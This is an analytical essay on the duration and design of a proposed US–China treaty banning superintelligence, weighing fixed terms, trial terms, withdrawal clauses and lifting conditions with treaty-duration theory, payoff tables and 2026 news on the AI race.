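Governments banned mining in Antarctica before anyone had found a deposit worth mining, but AI is already making money. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined revenue of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. A ban on superintelligence might still allow the systems that earn this money, but the revenue gives governments reason to think stronger AI could bring gains soon. Before accepting a ban, they would have to judge how much they were giving up and whether a rival was giving up less.

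That judgement depends on at least five unknowns:

- how large the danger is that all countries share
- whether the leading country would give up more than the countries behind it
- how countries would have divided the economic and military gains
- which country does better with the AI that a ban still allows
- which country could restart fastest if the ban ended

All five would remain even if inspectors could see inside every data centre and nobody cheated, but they are easily confused with doubts about compliance. An American official who says that a halt would help China may mean that China would secretly keep building, or that it would obey the halt and use the time to catch up in chips. Inspections would help only with the first problem.

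### What the two governments have said

After President Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. He said they needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the governments set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for telling each other about incidents.

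*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except for one term. The Chinese text refers to "AI" and the American one to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not a negotiation about the systems a superintelligence ban would cover.

Trump and Xi spoke about AI quite differently that week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Within hours Xi, standing next to him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi also said that the two countries could jointly prevent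 the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks, as described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). A government can support preventing misuse and still want to build the most powerful systems it can.

Cooperation had widened a little by November. Before another summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In an interview after the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI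 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These statements are weak evidence of what either government would accept in a negotiation, because a government that wants concessions has a reason to sound reluctant. But one of them, from September, suggests that Trump thinks the leader would lose most from restraint. He said he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

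### How the shared danger changes the bargain

The day before the Washington summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, thought the bigger risk was a few companies and countries controlling the technology. Roytburg notes that wealthy companies could most easily meet the safety rules OpenAI and Anthropic want, so the two companies' warnings may be partly self-interested. But the two companies are also inviting governments to restrict their own products.

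The size of the danger affects who gains from a ban, even though every country might suffer about equally if superintelligence went badly. In a simplified example, two states are racing to build superintelligence. If it goes badly, each loses 200. If it goes well, the state that builds it first gains 100 and the other loses 40. A ban that both obey prevents all of these outcomes. The table shows what the ban is worth to a state that cares only about its average payoff.

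| Chance that superintelligence goes badly | State with a 70% chance of winning | State with a 50% chance | State with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −55 | −28 | 0 |
| 10% | −32 | −7 | 18 |
| 20% | −6 | 16 | 38 |
| 30% | 19 | 39 | 59 |

Suppose one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the other 30 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, the leader loses more from a ban than the follower gains, so no side payment could make both willing to sign. At 20 per cent, the follower could compensate the leader and still gain. At 30 per cent, both gain without any payment. Governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether any deal could benefit both.

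Overconfidence can lead states to refuse a ban, just as a low estimate of the danger can. At a risk of 20 per cent, two evenly matched states would both gain from the ban, but if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, both refuse. This resembles Meyer's problem of states that each expect to grow stronger. There are already signs of such overconfidence. American officials talk about keeping their lead, while Chinese state media and commentators say that Washington asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

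### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead vary with the measure and the month. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, compared how well the two countries' models performed. It found that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had been 9 per cent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. A report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap in time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives its estimate in the headline. (An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run.)

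In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model it claimed performed about as well as the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

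These figures can't be converted into one another, because a gap of 6 per cent on a set of tests could represent two months of progress or ten, depending on how quickly scores are rising. They all indicate that the United States leads, and that its lead over the models China has released is probably less than a year.

The value of a lead of that size is less clear. If the first country to build superintelligence could use it to keep every other country from catching up, a four-month lead might be decisive, and the United States would give up far more than China by accepting a ban. If other countries could copy the system within a few months, the leader would give up only a brief advantage.

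Followers that copy the leader would also slow down if the leader stopped. Many Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on answers from a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found developers using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. To the extent that these developers depend on American models, a halt in American progress would slow them even if China never signed the ban.

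### Who would have received the gains

AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to how countries would have shared the gains from superintelligence, because it measures what sellers earn, and buyers may benefit more. Moonshot published Kimi K3 for anyone to download, so a company in Brazil or the United States can use it without paying Moonshot for access. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's team tried to use closed American models for defense, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

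The gains from superintelligence might spread less widely. A government that thought such a system could win a war would probably not let a company publish it. But a system that designed cheaper medicines or solar panels could benefit countries that had no part in building it. Current economic data don't help much in predicting how the gains would spread, because AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which Todd notes most forecasters predicted correctly.

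Military gains are harder to share, since one country's advantage usually makes its rivals less secure. Trump and Xi's agreement on military decisions doesn't address this problem, because it requires a human to approve major operations but doesn't limit how capable AI systems may be. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

A ban could protect countries outside the race from a dominant AI power, but it could also stop them from getting advanced AI cheaply a year or two after the leaders built it. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

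### Permitted AI and the ability to restart

A ban would move competition to the systems it still allowed, which might favour China. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese firms build leaner models and may give up some performance. If nobody could build more capable models, price would matter more, and Mozilla found Chinese models far cheaper to use.

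Who gains would also depend on how the ban defined the limit. If it capped the computing power used for training, the most efficient developer could build the most capable model. The Chinese company Z.AI says that its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If the ban instead capped capability, efficiency would lower a developer's costs but would not let it build a more capable model.

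The United States would have its own advantages, including more advanced chips for running permitted models. China's low costs may depend partly on distillation, which American companies are getting better at preventing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans, who said safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model.

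Access to chips would also affect who could restart fastest. Bessent said in November that China's efforts to build its own chips were "probably many years behind". He was defending American chip restrictions, so he had a reason to say they were working. But Chinese companies' dependence on foreign computing power also suggests that China is behind. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences meant to limit these companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

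If a ban ended today, the United States could probably restart faster than China, but that might change in ten years. Chinese commentators generally expect further chip controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, and companies would keep improving chips to run permitted AI. The terms of the ban could speed this up. Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, and China might ask for them again in return for signing. Agreeing to this would help China restart more quickly, unless the ban also restricted chips.

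### Would Koremenos's coders call the uncertainty high?

Koremenos's rule allows a "high" rating if shocks could substantially change the division of gains, or if it is very unclear how the agreement would work. Koremenos considers farm commodities very exposed to shocks and human rights much less so.

AI looks closer to coffee. In June 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models was the smallest that Bloomberg Intelligence had recorded. Five months later a single American rule threatened to double the time between Moonshot's releases. If that time went from six months to a year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. The forecast comes from anonymous sources, and the rule requires licences rather than cutting off all access. Still, governments negotiating a ban in November would have seen the race differently from governments negotiating in June.

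Forecasting errors also suggest high uncertainty. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
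| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation was still pending in October |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, made the largest errors, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. A diplomat who relied on independent experts in early 2025 would have underestimated how soon a ban would start to matter.

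But these are mostly forecasts of how capable AI would become, and Koremenos's rule is about how the gains are divided. If AI improves twice as fast as expected in every country, the stakes rise, but each country's share may stay the same. The errors also ran mostly in one direction, so forecasters could learn from them. Todd traced his own errors to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and to misjudging how quickly test scores rise once they start to move. He says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. The record is therefore strong evidence that governments misjudge the pace of AI, but weaker evidence that they can't tell who will benefit.

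A better reason for a "high" rating is how little anyone knows about running such an agreement. The incident channel is far simpler than a ban, since each government only has to warn the other. Yet EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments negotiating a ban would also have to decide which systems it covered and how to respond to an unclear test result.

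A coder could reasonably give a lower rating. Both governments know that the United States is ahead, so some of their disagreement is over a known imbalance, which Koremenos would call a distribution problem. A complete ban would also give every country the same rule, and its immediate effect would be clear, as it was for the missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated. If the danger is large enough, everyone gains a great deal from a ban and changes in the race matter less. In the table above, the ban is worth signing for all three states at a risk of 30 per cent.

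The case for rating uncertainty about the division of gains as "high" is stronger, mainly because the rule requires only that shocks could change the division substantially, and one did in the second half of 2026. Knowing who leads today doesn't remove that uncertainty, because a ban with no end date would have to suit governments for decades. The point about danger would be stronger if governments agreed that the danger was large, but their statements so far suggest that they don't.

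However, a coder would probably give this rating to any agreement on a fast-changing technology, and it doesn't measure whether the parties could later find out who had gained. A trial term helps the parties learn only if they can find that out.

### What governments would learn during a ban

Suppose the United States, China and other countries ban superintelligence for ten years and everyone complies. They would gather plenty of evidence, but much of it would not answer the questions that worried them at the start.

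| Unknown | Evidence available during the ban | How far it would be resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rules work and what enforcement costs | Inspections, disputes and budgets | Experience would largely settle it |
| Immediate economic cost | Cancelled projects, investment and company revenue | Experience would largely settle it |
| Whether safety methods work on permitted systems | Published research and shared tests | Experience would largely settle it |
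| Who does better with permitted AI | Sales, prices and military use | Visible, but it would keep shifting |
| Who could restart fastest | Chips, data centres, power supplies and researchers | Partly visible, but it would keep shifting |
| How dangerous superintelligence would have been | Tests on weaker systems | Mostly hidden |
| Who would have won the race | Almost none | Hidden |
| How countries would have divided the gains | Almost none | Hidden |

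Governments would learn most easily about enforcement. After a few years, they would know whether inspectors could tell a permitted data centre from a prohibited one, and how much inspections disrupted ordinary business. What they learned could reassure governments that had doubted whether others would comply, though it would not show that the ban had treated them fairly.

Governments could also measure the immediate economic cost, although national growth figures would be too noisy to help much. Forecasters saw no large effect of AI on GDP even as AI companies' revenue grew rapidly, so a ban's effect on growth might also be hard to detect. Cancelled data centres and falling investment would be easier to measure. None of these figures would include what superintelligence might have added to the economy, which could be far larger than the immediate cost.

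Governments could see each year who was ahead in the kinds of AI the ban still permitted, but one year's results would not settle who gained from the ban. China might take the lead with cheap models, and the United States might regain it with better chips. How quickly each country could restart work on superintelligence would also change, and it would be harder to observe because companies keep their research secret and governments might hide their plans. Like coffee harvests, both would keep changing, so governments would need to review them regularly, and a single trial period would be of little help.

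Governments might lower their estimate of the shared danger if safety researchers found a reliable way to control every permitted system, and raise it if attempts to do so kept failing. The planned exchange of testing methods could help American and Chinese officials draw the same conclusions from the same results. But superintelligence might behave differently from weaker systems, and a ban would prevent anyone from testing it directly.

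Negotiators would face a trade-off in deciding how strict to make the ban. If it allowed systems just short of superintelligence, researchers could learn more about the danger, but countries could also restart development much faster. A stricter ban would be safer while it lasted, but governments would know less when they reviewed it.

Governments would learn almost nothing about the danger of superintelligence from the absence of a disaster under a ban. If the ban works, nobody builds superintelligence, so it causes no disaster however dangerous it would have been. A government that put the chance of superintelligence going badly at 20 per cent should still put it at 20 per cent ten years later, unless research has given it a reason to change its estimate. Opponents might nevertheless cite the lack of a disaster as proof that the danger was exaggerated, and supporters might credit the ban.

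A ban would reveal even less about who would have won the race to superintelligence. At least for the most capable systems, it would prevent the comparison that Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts expected when they wrote that "Time will tell" whether the American or the Chinese approach gives better results. China's success with cheap permitted models would not show that it could have built superintelligence first, because the race might have depended on having the most chips.

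The Antarctic mining ban is easier to review in this respect than a ban on superintelligence would be, because it allows scientific research. Geologists could find a rich deposit without anyone mining it, and governments could then estimate its value and see whose territorial claims covered it. Governments have no equivalent survey for superintelligence, since the surest way to learn what it can do is to build it.

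Forecasts could fill some of the gap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It lists conditional questions, which ask what would follow if some event happened, among the remaining challenges. Asking who would have won without the ban is harder still, because the ban would prevent the race and nobody could check the answer. A forecaster with a good record on other questions might earn some trust, but a government that disliked the answer could easily dismiss it.

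All this makes a trial term less useful for learning. In the earlier numerical illustration, with uncertainty of 4 and little noise, renegotiating was worth 1.44 to each state and cost 1. If a ban hid half of that uncertainty, renegotiating would be worth only 0.60, less than its cost. A longer trial would not help with the hidden half, because the extra years would produce no signal about it.

Hidden losses might make a ban more stable, because no government could prove that it had lost out. Bowen and colleagues found that an agreement can last longer when the parties learn slowly whom it favours. But they assume that the parties start with the same beliefs, and a ban on superintelligence would do little to correct beliefs that were already far apart. After ten years, American and Chinese negotiators might each say that their own country would have won the race to superintelligence and demand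 better terms for renewing, and neither side would have the evidence to show that the other was wrong.

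## What the research predicts about an open-ended superintelligence ban

Negotiators would have that argument only if the ban came up for renewal. Most published drafts have no end date, so they would never need renewing.

### How long the proposed bans would last

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. It would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models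 with more than ten times that computing limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and has almost the same terms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition until two conditions are met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) is the main proposal with an end date, and assumes a limit on computing power similar to MIRI's.

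| Proposal | Term | Review and change | Leaving or ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Conference every three years; amendments need the consent of the United States and China | A state may leave on 12 months' notice after "extraordinary events" |
| Draft accompanying the book | Unlimited | Conference every three years; any member can block an amendment | The same |
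| Statement on Superintelligence | Until its conditions are met | None given | Requires scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" |
| Finke | Five years | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits | Members may extend by two years; a state may leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events |

The withdrawal clause in the two drafts copies the wording of older arms treaties but is much harder to use. During the year's notice, the departing state must give up or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even after it leaves, the remaining members may use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

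Neither draft's article on duration sets a condition for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development.

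Legislators have proposed national bans too. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described an American bill introduced that September as a permanent ban. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill as a first step towards such an agreement, but the government declined to support it, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. If either bill became law, a later legislature could repeal it without asking another country, so it would not bind a government as a treaty does.

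Finke observes that researchers have paid little attention to how an agreement to limit AI would end. His paper uses Koremenos and Nau's data on notice periods, but it does not model uncertainty about who gains. No published study seems to apply Koremenos's theory of duration to a superintelligence ban, so the predictions below are inferences from research on other treaties.

### What each mechanism predicts

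Each row of the table considers one mechanism as if the others did not exist.

| Mechanism | Prediction for a superintelligence ban |
|---|---|
| Learning who gains | A trial term, but only if the ban reveals who gains |
| Recurring shocks | A series of fixed terms |
| Cost of renegotiating | A long or indefinite term |
| Bargaining delay | A quicker agreement if the term is short |
| Veil of uncertainty | Easier agreement on an indefinite term |
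| Shifting power | A short term, if each side expects to grow stronger |
| Few prior agreements | No end date, but a withdrawal clause |

The learning model favors a trial term when governments are very uncertain about who will gain, as they are with superintelligence, but a ban would hide most of the evidence a trial is meant to provide. It would mainly show how well inspections work, which is a good reason to review the inspection rules early but a weaker reason to give the whole ban a trial term. This doesn't mean the model predicts an open-ended ban, because governments that fear a bad division of the gains and can't insure against it may prefer no agreement.

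Governments have a better reason to want an end date when shocks recur. A country that found the terms fair in 2027 might find them a burden by 2035, so Koremenos's insurance theory predicts that governments will ask for a series of fixed terms.

The difficulty of renegotiating counts against that solution, but how much depends on who has to agree. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only the United States and China would need to accept a change at first, so short terms might be practical for them. Under the book's draft, every member would have to accept an amendment, so renegotiation would be slow and any member could block it. But the two-country arrangement makes renegotiation easier by leaving everyone else out. India, for example, would be joining a ban that two other governments could rewrite, so it would have more reason to want an end date or an easy exit.

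Fearon's model predicts that an open-ended ban would take longer to negotiate, because governments hold out for better terms when those terms will last. They could hold out over terms such as the limit on training, the number of inspections and who sits on the governing council. Delay could also make the ban less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the talks took two extra years, a developer could stay within the same limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power two years earlier. Negotiators could lower the limit to compensate, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more computers. Governments that recognised this danger might concede sooner, since in Fearon's model the two sides reach agreement faster when delay harms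 both of them more.

The veil of uncertainty leads to the opposite prediction. Governments can reasonably guess who would benefit from a ten-year ban, because they know the United States leads and China's chips are behind. Nobody can make a good guess about who would benefit over the next fifty years, so an open-ended ban might seem fairer. However, governments give more weight to the near future. If they discount at 5 per cent a year, the first ten years account for 39 per cent of the value of a gain that lasts forever. The United States would also give up its lead on the first day, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan.

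Meyer's work on shifting power suggests that the United States and China will want a short term if each expects to gain on the other. For a similar reason, a third country that expected to become a major AI power might object to the proposed governing council, whose only initial members would be those two. It might demand a seat from the start, or an end date after which it could ask for one.

Copelovitch and Putnam found that pairs of states with fewer prior agreements were less likely to set a time limit and more likely to include an exit clause. The United States and China have only a short record of cooperation on AI, and neither has explained how their November agreement on military decisions will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pattern therefore suggests an indefinite treaty with a right to leave, as in the two drafts.

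But that prediction could change before anyone negotiated a ban. MIRI suggests that the United States and China work up to one, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs before negotiating limits. If they did this, they would have several prior agreements by the time they discussed a ban, and Copelovitch and Putnam's pattern would point towards a time limit. The two countries also have many agreements on other subjects, and it is unclear how much those should count.

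The predictions conflict most over shocks and the cost of talks. In the earlier illustration, states facing both fast change and costly talks renegotiated every 20 years.

Fearon's model and the veil of uncertainty also conflict, because they assume different things about what governments know. Fearon's model probably better describes bargaining over training limits and council seats, since American and Chinese officials can see which rules would help them now. The veil applies better to the distant future, since officials can't know who would be ahead in 2060.

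### When governments would accept each term

Counting the mechanisms on each side doesn't show which term governments would accept, because some matter much more than others. But the earlier trial-term illustration can show how the size of the common danger affects the choice. As before, the uncertain part of the division has variance 4, the noise has variance 1, risk aversion is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and renegotiating costs each state 1.

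Now suppose that a ban also gives each state a shared gain, s, in each of two periods, because it protects them all from the same danger. Having no agreement is worth 0. Uncertainty about the division costs each state 2 per period, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first, so the two kinds of ban are worth:

- open-ended ban: 1.9s − 3.8
- trial term: 1.9s − 3.36

The trial term is better by 0.44, because renegotiating brings a gain of 1.44 and a loss of 1. The last column of the table adds a one in ten chance that renegotiation fails, which would leave each state 10 worse off.

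| Shared gain, s | Open-ended ban | Trial term | Trial term that may lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.95 | −0.51 | −1.51 |
| 1.9 | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.34 | 1.34 |

If renegotiation always succeeds, states reject both bans when the shared gain is 1.5, accept only the trial term when it is 1.9, and accept either when it is 3. The result at 1.9 illustrates Koremenos's argument that an end date can make an agreement possible. The risk that renegotiation fails lowers the value of the trial term by 1. States then accept neither ban at 1.9, and at 3 they do better with the open-ended one.

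The result depends on how much the states lose if renewal fails. If they only went without an agreement in the second period, each would lose 2.34 when the shared gain is 3. A one in ten chance of that loss would reduce the trial term's value by only 0.23, so the trial term would still be the better choice. This case roughly describes coffee quotas or tariffs, where governments lose the benefits of cooperation for a while and can restore them later.

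A cost of 10 represents something worse than a period without a treaty. If a superintelligence ban lapsed for a year and somebody built a system that no government could control, a new treaty could not undo it. Even if the system stayed under control, its owner might gain a lasting advantage and have no reason to sign again, so the cost could be far higher than 10. At a cost of 100, the trial term would lose its advantage once the chance of failure reached just under half a per cent.

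An open-ended ban could also collapse if the United States or China withdrew. The comparison therefore depends on how much more likely a collapse is under a trial term. If the harm from a collapse is set at 10, the trial term is worse when it raises the risk of collapse by more than 4.4 percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of this added risk for a superintelligence ban.

If states can learn the division of gains once and then keep a fairer one forever, the two-period example understates the benefit of a trial. With no final period, renegotiating after the first would be worth 14.4, and a one in ten chance of failure would outweigh this only if the loss from failure exceeded 134. But under a superintelligence ban, states could not learn much of the division, and the rest would keep changing. In the earlier example, where a ban kept states from resolving half the uncertainty, renegotiating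 left them worse off, so the open-ended ban would be better even if the talks were certain to succeed.

### Would leaders who fear extinction care about relative gains?

Supporters of a ban can object that this analysis focuses too much on which state gains more. If leaders believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, they would be unlikely to refuse a treaty because a rival might benefit slightly more from it. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, compares a ban to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

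In the example, this objection means that s is very large. States would then accept either kind of ban and care mainly about which is less likely to collapse. That favours an open-ended ban if governments are less likely to withdraw from it than to fail to renew a fixed-term one. This objection is the best argument that the usual preference for fixed terms would not apply to superintelligence.

However, it requires both governments to believe that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it. A leader who thinks a rival's system would be deadly but his own would be safe gains much less from a ban that stops both. Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is closer to this position. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development, though they argue that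 even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be reason enough to do so.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that fear of a catastrophe makes governments accept stricter terms, but not necessarily a permanent commitment. Finke notes that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. He credits such beliefs with persuading states to accept nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found too intrusive. Yet a few years after the crisis, Italy and West Germany still objected to an NPT of unlimited duration, partly because they feared for their industries and their standing in Europe. They might have felt differently if the treaty had also made the nuclear powers disarm, just as a superintelligence ban would stop every country from building superintelligence.

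The shared fear that unites states can also fade. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, but their alliance broke down soon after they won. If later leaders stopped fearing superintelligence, an open-ended ban would at least require them to withdraw publicly.

### Four ways to write the term

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have agreed to ban superintelligence and are deciding how long the ban should last. The table shows what would happen under four designs if they later disagreed about whether to keep it.

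| Design | If governments can't agree | Who can end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of ten years | The ban ends in year ten | Any government whose consent is needed for renewal |
| Trial term, then a vote on permanence | The ban continues or ends, depending on the treaty's default rule | Whoever can win or block the vote |
| Open-ended ban with withdrawal | The ban continues | Each government, for itself |
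| Ban lifted when stated conditions are met | The ban continues | Whoever judges the conditions |

A fixed term requires the least commitment from a government that is unsure about a ban. It limits how long the government could be stuck with a bad bargain, and negotiators could probably agree on it sooner, before AI becomes more capable. Koremenos's argument implies that governments are also more likely to keep a promise if it ends before circumstances change too much. Finke also rates a time limit highly for precedent and for ease of verification, because everyone can agree on whether a date has passed.

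A fixed-term ban would expire whether or not superintelligence had become safe to build. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the alignment problem. Governments would also have reason to prepare for the ban's expiry, and Finke expects companies to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. If the renewal talks failed, every country would become legally free at the same moment to start building superintelligence, possibly with chips and staff ready.

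Negotiators could instead agree to a trial term of perhaps five years, followed by a vote on making the ban permanent. This would suit governments that mainly doubt whether the ban would work, since five years of inspections would resolve many of their doubts. It would also let a leader sign without promising anything about the distant future. The NPT shows that a treaty can become permanent after an initial term, even if important allies refuse permanence at the start.

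But members would vote on a superintelligence ban without much evidence about who had gained from it, and pressure and side bargains might decide the result, as with the NPT in 1995. Either default rule would also cause a problem. If the ban lapses unless members vote to keep it, the trial has the same weakness as a fixed term. If it continues unless they vote to end it, governments that fear a permanent ban will see that they are being asked to accept one. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, which would let either country impose the default outcome.

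Finke's proposal is a variation on the trial term. The members would spend the five years setting up an organisation to propose safety conditions for relaxing the limits, and they would all have to accept those conditions. If they did not, they could agree to extend the limits by two years. Otherwise the agreement would end, so a government that wanted to resume development could do so by rejecting both the conditions and the extension.

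An open-ended ban with a right to withdraw avoids that problem because it survives a failed negotiation. It also has precedents in the biological, chemical and landmine bans. If a small country leaves, the rest remain bound, and a government that regrets leaving can rejoin. Huikuri (2023) calculates that the United States spent only 107 days outside the Paris Agreement after its first withdrawal.

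This design works much less well when the departing country is one the ban depends on. If China left, the United States would have little reason to stay, so the ban could collapse at any time, with only the notice period as warning. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by making a departing state give up its AI chips. But this removes most of the insurance that a right to withdraw is supposed to provide. A government that found the ban unfair could leave only by becoming weaker, so it might refuse to join. It is also doubtful that anyone could make the United States or China hand over its chips. The draft's commentary suggests that each could agree beforehand to install switches that let the other disable its chips.

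The right notice period for withdrawal depends on whom the clause is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give the remaining members time to secure the departing state's chips. Finke wanted to protect a member threatened by a country outside the agreement that had bought enough chips to catch up. He recommended four months' notice so that members could respond in time, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

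Conditions for lifting the ban would tie its length to the reason for having it. A government could tell its citizens that it had not given up superintelligence forever, and no one would have a fixed end date to prepare for. The Statement on Superintelligence takes this approach by requiring "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, which is easier to defend in public than an arbitrary number of years.

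None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the main nuclear, biological and climate agreements, sets specific conditions for ending it entirely, so they offer little guidance on writing such conditions into a superintelligence ban. Conditions that measure safety well also tend to be hard to verify. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A ban that ended when the system passed the first test would have ended too soon.

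Setting conditions for lifting the ban would not remove the dispute over relative gains either, because someone has to decide whether they have been met. The country best placed to restart development would have a reason to say they have, and its rival would have a reason to disagree. If both must agree, either can keep the ban in force indefinitely. If a panel of scientists decides, both governments have to trust it with a decision that could affect their survival. The Madrid Protocol's procedure for lifting the Antarctic mining ban avoids some of this difficulty because governments vote on new rules instead of relying on experts to certify a fact.

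Negotiators could also give different parts of a treaty different durations. Scher and colleagues' draft lets a technical body adjust training limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto, while the prohibition stays in place. A treaty could go further by setting no end date for the prohibition but requiring governments to renegotiate every five years how much permitted AI each country may run and who pays for inspections. That would give them some protection against shocks without creating a period in which anyone could lawfully build superintelligence.

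As with Harstad's long treaty, the country that did best under the old terms could refuse new ones. To give it a reason to accept, the treaty could suspend some permitted uses of AI for everyone until countries agreed on new terms. But a country that made little use of permitted AI would lose little from the suspension, and could hold out longer than the others.
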